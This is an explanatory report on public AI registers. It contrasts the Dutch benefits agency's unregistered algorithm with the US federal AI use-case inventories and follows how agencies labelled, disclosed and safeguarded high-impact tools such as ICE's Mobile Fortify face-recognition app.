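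In May 2025 the same auditors criticised an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance"), which the benefits agency has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. To prevent these debts, the agency offers the parents a personal adviser who helps them report changes in income or household on time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm. The system may well have helped many of the people it selected. But colleagues who investigated abuse could read the advisers' notes of their conversations, so a parent who admitted a mistake to her adviser might have given evidence to a fraud investigator.

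The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on an article in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. The agency could meet the government's deadline if it published an entry by the end of the month, but it had left the algorithm unregistered for more than a year and a half after public criticism from the country's highest auditor. It could hardly have overlooked the system, and the episode concerned the same benefit that had led parliament to demand a register. This is the strongest case for a legal duty with a penalty for ignoring it.

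It is unclear whether the data protection authority has ever cited a register entry in an enforcement decision. In the childcare and student-grant cases, it acted after others had raised the alarm. Its most recent criticism of the tax office came from its own inspection, in which the tax office failed on 10 of 12 aspects of data protection. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the tax office could not show that people meaningfully reviewed the output of its algorithms, and did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. A promise of human review in a register entry would not have revealed that the tax office lacked evidence of meaningful review. A spokesperson for the tax office said that bringing data protection up to standard everywhere would take several more years.

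The authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023, so it is the most obvious body to read the register systematically. But *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the authority's budget will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million.

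## United States: what the federal AI inventories contain

The United States already has the legal duty that the Dutch government keeps postponing. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly use-case inventory, a list of the ways they use or plan to use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to compile these inventories and combines them into one public file. The 2025 file has 3,611 entries. Agencies labelled 445 of them "high-impact" because of their effects on people's rights or safety.

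### The order, the law and the memoranda

President Trump introduced the inventories through Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020. Congress made them a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, which became law on 23 December 2022.

The Act's inventory duty is temporary. Section 7225, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, gave OMB 60 days to start requiring inventories and obliges it to continue "for a period of 5 years". The duty therefore ends between December 2027 and February 2028, depending on when the five years began. Unless Congress extends it, the inventories will then depend again on the 2020 order, which a president can revoke without Congress. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after returning to office, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*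 (2026).

OMB sets the details in memoranda. Its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required safeguards for AI uses it labeled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum kept the inventories and the idea of minimum safeguards, but merged the two labels into "high-impact AI". The new label is also narrower. According to Brookings, the old labels covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the new one requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for it.

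The inventories may now appear under another name. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a cable that extended "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI, to the department's emails, speeches and websites while preserving legal language. The same month, the data page for the Department of Transportation's inventory was titled *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). The page still cites the 2020 order, the Act and the 2025 memorandum as its legal basis.

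### What agencies can leave out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* exempts three broad areas:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit an inventory.
- Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system.
- Agencies leave out basic and applied research, unless they are developing a tool for their own use, the AI already has a significant influence on decisions about individuals, or they have an approved agreement to put it into operation.

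The statutory definition of an agency also excludes the Federal Election Commission, government laboratories run by contractors, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

The defence exemption keeps some of the most consequential uses out of the inventories. Brookings mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the data company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. No inventory has to include such a use. The inventories also don't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in 2025, although the team isn't among OMB's exemptions.

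An agency may also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public on grounds that would justify refusing a freedom-of-information request. OMB forbids withholding an entry to hide inefficiency or unlawful conduct or to avoid embarrassment, and tells agencies to publish whatever fields they can. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent online tally of OMB's 2025 file, counts 24 entries with details withheld, 15 of them from NASA. The full number of withheld entries could be higher, because agencies may remove an entry from the public list altogether.

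### From an ordinary use to a high-impact one

For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to report to OMB by 22 December and publish their lists by 28 January 2026. OMB had postponed these deadlines after a 43-day government shutdown. Agencies must list AI uses in development, in a pilot or in full operation, and must keep a discontinued use on the list for one more year. If they are unsure whether a use belongs, they should include it.

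The entry for an ordinary use has up to 23 fields, depending on the use's stage and risk. Officials give the system's name, the office and a contact address, then describe the problem, the expected benefits and the system's output. Other fields cover the supplier, security approval, training data, personal information and source code. No field covers the error rate or the legal basis.

In one field, agencies list the demographic variables that a model explicitly uses. An official answering honestly about the Dutch childcare benefits model would presumably have had to list nationality. An entry for the Dutch student-grant checks would have revealed much less, because age was the only demographic variable among their three criteria.

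For widely used commercial tools, an agency only has to certify that it uses them. OMB lists 20 categories, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code, sorting emails and unlocking phones with facial recognition. If 40 offices use a chatbot to draft letters, the agency can report it once, without describing the product or its safeguards. OMB thought it impractical to require an entry for every instance, but the law did not allow it to leave these tools out. Some agencies add more detail. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, includes a separate file that estimates the number of licences.

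Because of this shortcut, the AI that most civil servants use barely shows up in the total of 3,611, though the shortcut is sensible for a tool that books meeting rooms. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the government technology news site FedScoop. Agencies also apply the shortcut inconsistently. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 individual entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

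A general-purpose tool can also pose serious risks without having its own inventory entry. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former soldiers, gives its staff two chatbots for work that may involve patient information. Its inspector general found that the department had not identified either chatbot as high-impact, and that its leaders compared them to search engines. The department did apply the label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinical notes. A mistake in a chatbot's summary of a doctor's notes could harm the patient just as much as a mistake in the scribe's draft.

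High-impact uses always need individual entries. A use is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, according to the 2025 memorandum as quoted in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Some kinds of use, such as biometrics and law enforcement, are high-impact by default, but the agency can decide that a particular use does not meet the definition.

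Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must fill in nine more fields. Eight cover safeguards: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, a way to appeal, and consultation with users and the public. In the ninth, the agency describes what effects the system could have and how it identified them.

### A facial recognition app in the inventory

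Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) each have an entry for it in the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*. The table condenses ICE's entry from January 2026, as it appears in an online viewer of the inventory.

| Field | ICE's answer |
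|---|---|
| Stage and label | Deployed, high-impact |
| Type and topic | Computer vision, law enforcement |
| Problem | Confirming identities in the field when officers have limited information and must search several systems |
| Expected benefits | Faster and more efficient identification |
| Output | Possible matches with biographic information, and text read from identity documents |
| In use since | 20 May 2025 |
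| Developer | Contractors and in-house staff; CBP's supplier is NEC |
| Security approval | Yes |
| Training data | ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models; see CBP's entry |
| Personal information | Yes |
| Demographic variables | None |
| Custom code | Yes |
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring | Protocols in development |
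| Staff training | "Development of monitoring protocols" |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeal process | In progress |
| Feedback from users | In progress |
| Potential impacts | To be identified during the impact assessment |

If the app matched a man in the street with the record of someone due for deportation, he could learn from the entry which agencies run the app, which company supplies the matching technology and roughly how it works. The entry doesn't include how often the app confuses two people, how sure an officer must be before detaining someone, or how to contest a match. It lists "None" under demographic variables, but a face-matching model can make more mistakes with some groups even if nobody enters their race or age.

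ICE listed pre-deployment testing as still in progress, though the app had been in use for eight months. Under staff training, it seems to have pasted its answer about monitoring. But the entry is unusually candid, since ICE stated publicly that it had begun using facial recognition on people before working out what the effects might be.

FedScoop credits the news site 404 Media with first reporting the use of Mobile Fortify, before it appeared in the inventory. Because the inventories are annual, an agency can use a tool for many months before having to disclose it.

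### Why the totals disagree

| Inventory | Uses | Agencies with entries | Labelled as affecting rights or safety, or as high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | About 1,200 | 20 | No such label |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | No such label |
| 2024, first count | 1,757 | 37 | About 13% |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 | 351 (16.5%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 (12.3%) |

Reports that AI use grew by 70% and that it more than doubled use the same 2025 total but different totals for 2024. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) announced the first 2024 results in mid-January 2025, with more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies. OMB kept adding late submissions and updates, and by 23 January its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Government Executive measured growth from an earlier count of 1,757 and got 105%. Brookings and FedScoop used the later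 count and got 69% and "nearly 70%", respectively. The lower growth estimate is better because it compares two nearly complete inventories.

Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Changes in reporting may also partly explain the apparent drop between 2022 and 2023, since NASA had one of the two longest lists in 2022.

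The number of agencies varies for a different reason. Brookings counted 41 agencies with individual entries in 2025, while Government Executive refers to 56 "submitting agencies". The 56 probably also include agencies that use no AI, which still have to notify OMB, and agencies that use only commercial tools from the list of 20 categories.

Fewer than a third of the 3,611 entries describe AI that an agency has clearly put into full operation. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses in development and 314 retired ones. The other 338 have no recognisable stage. These figures fit Brookings' finding that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or still in development.

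Science is the largest category, with 758 entries, mostly because of NASA. Administration, information technology, law enforcement and health follow. The entries range from machine learning on small satellites to tools at the Department of Health and Human Services that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

### Who decides what is high-impact

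The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, the Department of Justice 114 and the Department of Homeland Security 55. The Department of Health and Human Services has only two high-impact uses, although its list of 447 total uses is the longest in the government. Its work may involve fewer decisions about individuals, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Agencies apply the "high-impact" label differently. Brookings found that ICE marked a use as not high-impact if its output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. CBP, which is in the same department, applied the label even to tools that it said were never the sole basis for a decision. Two Department of Justice offices listed what appears to be the same program, PATTERN, but only one called it high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and has played a part in decisions on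 early release.

Across the government, agencies decided that 110 AI uses that were high-impact by default did not meet the definition of high-impact. In January 2026, this group included 46 of the Department of Homeland Security's active uses, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that the tool's outputs were "limited to normalized address data". That may be accurate, but officers can use an address to decide whose home to visit.

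Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because a person usually acts on its output. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover many harmless tools and create more paperwork for agencies, but agencies would find it harder to avoid the test by adding an official who approves whatever the software recommends.

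The "high-impact" label could soon cover fewer uses of AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

The number of labelled uses has not yet fallen sharply under the narrower definition. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by name between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried one of the old labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained the label for the first time. Brookings had to match names because some agencies publish no stable identification numbers, which OMB's instructions allow them to omit from the public version.

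### Early checks on accuracy

The first inventories were poor. Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2022 that many agencies had not published one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies. Three had reported no uses of AI, five had provided comprehensive information for every use, and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some had not stated a system's stage of development or whether the public could see the entry. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

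GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded in March 2024 by sending GAO its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that the inventory still had gaps.

GAO compared the agencies' AI inventories with the official instructions and interviewed officials. This approach makes it easier to spot missing answers than systems left out of the inventories. Some inconsistencies have persisted, and Brookings found that in recent inventories some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times, while others did not list them.

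### Blank safeguards in the 2025 inventory

OMB's file for 2025 is much easier to analyse than the early lists, but many of its most important fields are empty. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted agencies' answers for the 445 high-impact uses as follows:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
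| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Staff training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

For each safeguard, around 71% of the entries have no answer. The site's introduction attributes the missing answers to "seven in ten agencies", but the table counts entries. An established appeal process is the rarest safeguard, recorded in 16 of 445 cases.

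The rules allow many of the blank safeguard fields, because agencies have to complete them only for fully deployed uses. MeriTalk reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 138 deployed uses of any kind. At least 77 of its 215 high-impact uses were therefore in development, in a pilot or retired, and so exempt.

Brookings has the more telling figure because it looked only at deployed high-impact uses, and it found that more than 85% of them lacked some of the required information. It counted safeguards still in progress as missing, which is stricter than counting only blanks but reasonable for systems already in use. In January, agencies could still answer "in progress" without breaking the rules because OMB had given them until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. An agency that left an answer blank for a deployed use broke the reporting instructions regardless of that deadline.

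According to Martorana, then the federal government's chief information officer, the 2024 inventories showed that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses affecting rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the uses affecting rights had a way to appeal or opt out. In the 2025 file, only about 8% of high-impact uses have a completed impact assessment. The two years are not strictly comparable because the labels and the mix of stages have changed, but the changes in definition can hardly explain such a large fall.

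Agencies may have stopped describing safeguards that they still apply. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its risk management in more detail in 2024, and said the missing information gave her "a lot less confidence" in the people running the systems. The department's press secretary told Military Times that it continuously monitors deployed high-impact uses and discontinues any that it can't bring into compliance, but the public can't check this without the missing detail.

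In one informative entry, the same department reported that a tool for filling in forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances was 98.12% accurate and had helped with more than 181,000 forms. If the rate refers to whole forms, about 3,400 contained a mistake. A veterans' group could ask how many of those mistakes the claims staff caught.

The gaps are more worrying in law enforcement. The FBI had nine deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, and an outside analysis found that it had not completed the required safeguards for any of them, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Most of the nine appear to rely on suppliers' products, but some entries give only a generic label instead of the supplier's name. The Department of Justice also combines tools used by several offices into single entries, which avoids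 duplicates but can hide differences in how each office uses them.

Agencies can fill the gaps during the year. In July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline, the Department of Homeland Security published a revised list with answers in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. But some previously answered fields were now blank. CBP decided, without explaining why, that an app travellers use to confirm their identity was no longer high-impact, and erased the app's safeguard answers. ICE moved its licence plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had been "in progress". A count of blank fields therefore doesn't distinguish safeguards that an agency never reported from those it reported and then deleted.

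The revision also exposed an error that no one could have found by counting blanks. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as still in development. The July version gave the tool's start date as June 2025, so ICE had already been using it for about seven months when it published the January entry.

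## United States: what followed from the inventories

When a federal agency labels an AI use "high-impact", it takes on duties that don't apply to the rest of its inventory, and it must stop the use if it can't meet them. The deadline for meeting them was 3 April 2026. Some agencies stopped systems, some removed the label instead, and several of the largest published no update.

### How the label can lead to a shutdown

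The 2025 memorandum by Vought sets out the duties. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency has to test it with realistic outcomes in mind. If officials can't see the code, they can send the system queries and study its answers. They also write an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

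Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it and train the staff who use it. People affected by its decisions should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". If the system falls short of the minimum safeguards, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

Suppose Norhaven's benefit selector belonged to a federal agency. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a benefit. Under the memorandum, no system is too simple to count as AI, so even a logistic regression would probably qualify. The agency would have to assess what happens to claimants when their payments stop automatically and give them a way to appeal, or else switch the selector off.

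There are three ways to keep a system running without all the safeguards:

- The agency can run it as a pilot of limited scale and duration, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies this. Where possible, people must be able to opt out.
- The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to give reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year.
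- An official can decide that a use on the presumed list doesn't actually meet the definition of high-impact, and document the decision for the chief AI officer.

Agencies are supposed to publish a summary of every waiver and every such decision, with the reasons. But the chief AI officer, who controls all three exits, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The third exit is the easiest to use because the memorandum doesn't require anyone to recertify the decision each year.

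### The extensions of 2024

Agencies had already missed one deadline. The Biden administration's memorandum required them to have similar safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 for uses affecting rights or safety, or to stop those uses (FedScoop, 2024). The first count of that year's inventory found 227 such uses. Of these, 206 (about 91%) received extensions of up to one year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024*.

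Agencies had to ask OMB for this extra time by 15 October, according to an earlier MeriTalk article. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024) reports that they asked because they had trouble arranging independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and completing impact assessments. OMB considered these reasons, the agencies' efforts to comply and the possible effect on critical government work. The effect on critical work was a serious consideration because 145 of the 227 uses belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, and switching off a medical tool in one of its hospitals can also harm patients.

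The large number of extensions is compatible with Martorana's report that agencies had completed most of the impact assessments and independent evaluations for such uses. An agency needed an extension if a system lacked even one safeguard, and some agencies may have finished the work between asking in October and reporting in December. Most of the systems may therefore have had some safeguards, but the extensions meant that the rule to stop using systems without all the required safeguards had almost no immediate effect.

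The longest extensions would have ended in December 2025. By then the new memorandum had moved the deadline to April 2026, about 16 months after the original one.

### What agencies did at the April deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the best account of what happened next. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their new inventories with the old ones. The table shows the main results.

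| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring plans |
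| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Changed two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot from high-impact to not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop anything; its inventory had no risk labels |
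| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no updated inventory |

The Department of Veterans Affairs has the strongest result. Its high-impact uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the department completed the paperwork for every one it kept in use. Each completed field gives an inspector or a veterans' group a specific claim to test, though it doesn't prove that the safeguard works. The department also reported taking four systems out of use. It did so under a rule that applied because they were labeled high-impact, without waiting for a complaint or a court order.

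The claims from Labor and NASA are harder to check. Labor's previous inventory had no risk levels, so readers couldn't tell which high-impact uses had disappeared. NASA said its remaining high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed two of those safeguards as unfinished.

The Energy Department's decision to remove the label from two chatbots may well have been right, since staff mostly use Copilot for office work. But it also ended the department's duty to apply the safeguards, just as the deadline arrived. An outsider could not judge the decision without knowing what staff used the chatbots for.

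Agencies made almost no use of waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (autumn 2025) reviewed 20 agencies' plans for complying with the memorandum. Most described a procedure for granting waivers, but none said the agency had granted one. In April 2026, FedScoop found a waiver in Energy's inventory, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived the tool's independent review, which wasn't required because the department classed the tool as not high-impact.

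Waivers were probably scarce because agencies found it easier to remove a label, call a system a pilot or leave a field unfinished than to explain to OMB why they needed an exemption. Another possible explanation is that agencies met the safeguards, but the April results make that hard to believe.

The Department of Homeland Security was partly shut down for lack of funding when the deadline passed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since "people knew this deadline was coming up". In the revision that it finally published in July, the department retired two high-impact tools at ICE, as FedScoop reported:

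- "Hurricane Score" rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while the authorities processed their immigration cases. ICE had used it since February 2019.
- A résumé screening tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 scored applicants for jobs at ICE. It had been in use only since January 2026.

Either retirement could have affected many people. ICE's reason for dropping Hurricane Score isn't known. If ICE dropped it because it could not meet the safeguards, that would be the most important result of the inventory process. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as it had hoped. Bad publicity would explain the résumé tool's retirement at least as well as the April deadline does. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI screening system led ICE to send recruits to offices without training, although that may have been a different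 system.

### The hiring memo and the power to choose a label

Agencies have classified their own uses from the start, and the Department of Homeland Security was changing labels before the 2025 memorandum. In 2024 it first put 33% of its uses in the categories for rights and safety, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended up at about 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. The department left a translator that ICE was developing to talk with people who don't speak English out of the rights category. Just Security, a law and policy website, objected that officers would probably use it to explain people's rights and deadlines. ICE's translator for immigration interviews, which may be the same tool, is now labeled high-impact.

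OPM's August 2026 memo applied the current definition to hiring. Vought's memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for federal employment decisions, and specifically mentions pre-employment screening. But OPM concluded that agencies could usually treat hiring tools as not high-impact if they write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring statistics. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed any AI in hiring needed the full safeguards.

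OPM's argument depends on the words "principal basis". According to the memo, as quoted by FedScoop, AI output generally isn't the principal basis for a decision when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the result. OPM avoided claiming that human involvement is enough, because Vought's memorandum explicitly allows the label even when a person oversees the decision. In OPM's view, the official's own review provides the reasons for the decision, so the AI output is only an aid.

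This is reasonable for a manager who reads one applicant's file, checks an AI summary against it and makes up her own mind. It works less well when there are many applications. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software scores them all, and the manager carefully reviews the top 20. Her review provides an independent reason for hiring one of the 20, but the other 380 are rejected because of their scores, without anyone reviewing their files. A strict reading of OPM's test would make the tool high-impact for those 380, but an agency in a hurry could easily apply the test only to the person it hired.

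Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but called its treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of a problem. Under the memorandum, a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, strongly influencing who gets a job, without anyone having to test it for bias or monitor it. ICE had labelled its résumé tool high-impact in January. After OPM's memo, another agency with a similar tool could omit the label and cite OPM in support.

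OPM also reminded agencies that the label "is not a prohibition on adoption", which gives them less reason to avoid it. If a hiring tool works well, the agency should be able to test it and offer rejected applicants a review without giving it up.

Officials sometimes also raise a use to high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security did so in its July revision for an airport security tool called Answer Engine. It described the tool's safeguards but called an appeal process "not applicable". Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

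### The Small Business Administration's unlisted pilot

The Small Business Administration (SBA) backs loans to small companies and issued emergency loans during the Covid-19 pandemic. It published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development.

The agency had used AI long before that. In 2021 it deployed a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in the pandemic loan programmes, according to FedScoop's report on GAO's findings. It later discontinued the tool. A business owner whose loan was flagged could not have found the tool in an inventory.

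In May 2026 GAO recommended that the SBA establish proper procedures for reporting its AI uses, and the SBA agreed, according to ExecutiveGov. Later that month, a House committee advanced a bill that would make the agency report on its AI every year.

The SBA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, followed in September with a management advisory, described in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The watchdog had found that the new inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot is probably the project listed in contracting documents as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", for which the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January. The SBA said in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

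The inspector general believed that the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument, because Vought lists detecting fraud in government services among the presumed high-impact uses. The managers could reply that a flag only starts an investigation, so the investigator's evidence would be the principal basis for any action. But an investigation can be costly for a small company, and wrongful flags can fall unevenly on different groups, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

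Even if the pilot was high-impact, the SBA might not have had to apply every safeguard, since the memorandum exempts small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified. The SBA still had to list the pilot. The inspector general made six recommendations, including a process for collecting all AI uses, a better way to identify high-impact ones, and a working board to oversee AI. The SBA accepted all six, and the inspector general will close each one after seeing evidence that the agency has acted on it.

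The inventory helped even though the pilot was missing from it. The legal duty to list AI uses was a clear standard, and the inspector general could easily show from the published list that the SBA had not met it. But somebody with access to the agency had to discover the pilot first. The SBA agreed to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. The advisory left open the most important question, whether the agency will test this model or give flagged borrowers an appeal.

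### Mobile Fortify before and after its entry

The face-recognition app Mobile Fortify was already controversial when the Department of Homeland Security listed it in its AI inventory on 28 January 2026. 404 Media had revealed the app in June 2025, about five weeks after ICE began using it, citing a leaked email that told officers to use it on people they could not identify. In September nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, and in November a coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) did the same. When 404 Media asked about the technology in October, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

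The journalists had also obtained an internal privacy analysis under freedom-of-information law. It showed that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep their photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Neither fact is in ICE's inventory entry, although both matter to anyone an officer stops.

Besides the start date, the inventory contained the first official confirmation that the matching technology came from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The department had told *The Washington Post* that the app was subject to "formal privacy oversight" with "strict limits", as Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* recounts. Critics could now respond by quoting ICE's own entry, which showed that safeguards were unfinished.

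*WIRED* published an article based on the new details, which Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* discussed at length. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) used the whole inventory to argue that ICE was acquiring surveillance tools while disobeying judges. But the senators had written their letter more than four months before the entry appeared. Illinois and Chicago also sued in January, and their complaint put the number of scans at more than 100,000, a figure that isn't in ICE's entry.

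A court case in Oregon revealed how officers used Mobile Fortify. During one operation, an officer photographed a woman and ran her picture through the app. It returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", and a second search returned somebody else. On 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that he found ICE had probably made unlawful arrests without a warrant by failing to assess whether each person was likely to escape.

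The testimony also cast doubt on the department's decision not to label Palantir's ELITE tool high-impact, which rested on the claim that it produced only address data. Officers described it in court as a map, "kind of like Google Maps", of people with some connection to the immigration system, who could include people who had become citizens. One officer called its leads generally "not accurate". The court record indicates that officers used it to find areas where many such people lived. They may still have made each arrest for other reasons, so a lawyer could argue that ELITE was never the principal basis for an arrest. But it could influence which neighbourhoods officers chose for checking number plates, and because it was exempt, no one had to test it or offer an appeal.

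The injunction is about arrests, so it did not ban Mobile Fortify or correct ELITE's label. Biometric Update's account of the case mentions testimony, videos and an ICE memo on arrests as evidence, but not the inventory.

After the April deadline, FedScoop still described Mobile Fortify as deployed, and the department had published nothing to show that the missing safeguards were in place. If they were still missing, the memorandum required ICE to stop using the app. In June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to offer a face-recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Biometric Update thought the app was probably Mobile Fortify. Use of the technology was therefore set to grow in the same year that the government disclosed it, labelled it and was supposed to assess it.

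### Who could punish an agency

Vought's memorandum sets no penalty for a false or missing entry, and the stop rule relies on each agency to switch off its own systems. OMB seems best placed to punish an agency for such an entry, since it writes the reporting instructions, can ask agencies to document their safeguards and can hold "periodic accountability reviews". As the president's budget office, it also has plenty of informal influence.

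Members of the public can't easily use the memorandum in court either, because it states that it creates no rights for them. A man whom Mobile Fortify misidentified probably couldn't win a case just by showing that ICE had skipped the impact assessment. He would need to rely on another law, such as the limits on warrantless arrests in the Oregon case. GAO and the inspectors general can investigate and embarrass an agency, but their recommendations aren't binding. Congress could cut an agency's funding or penalize noncompliance, but so far it has done neither.

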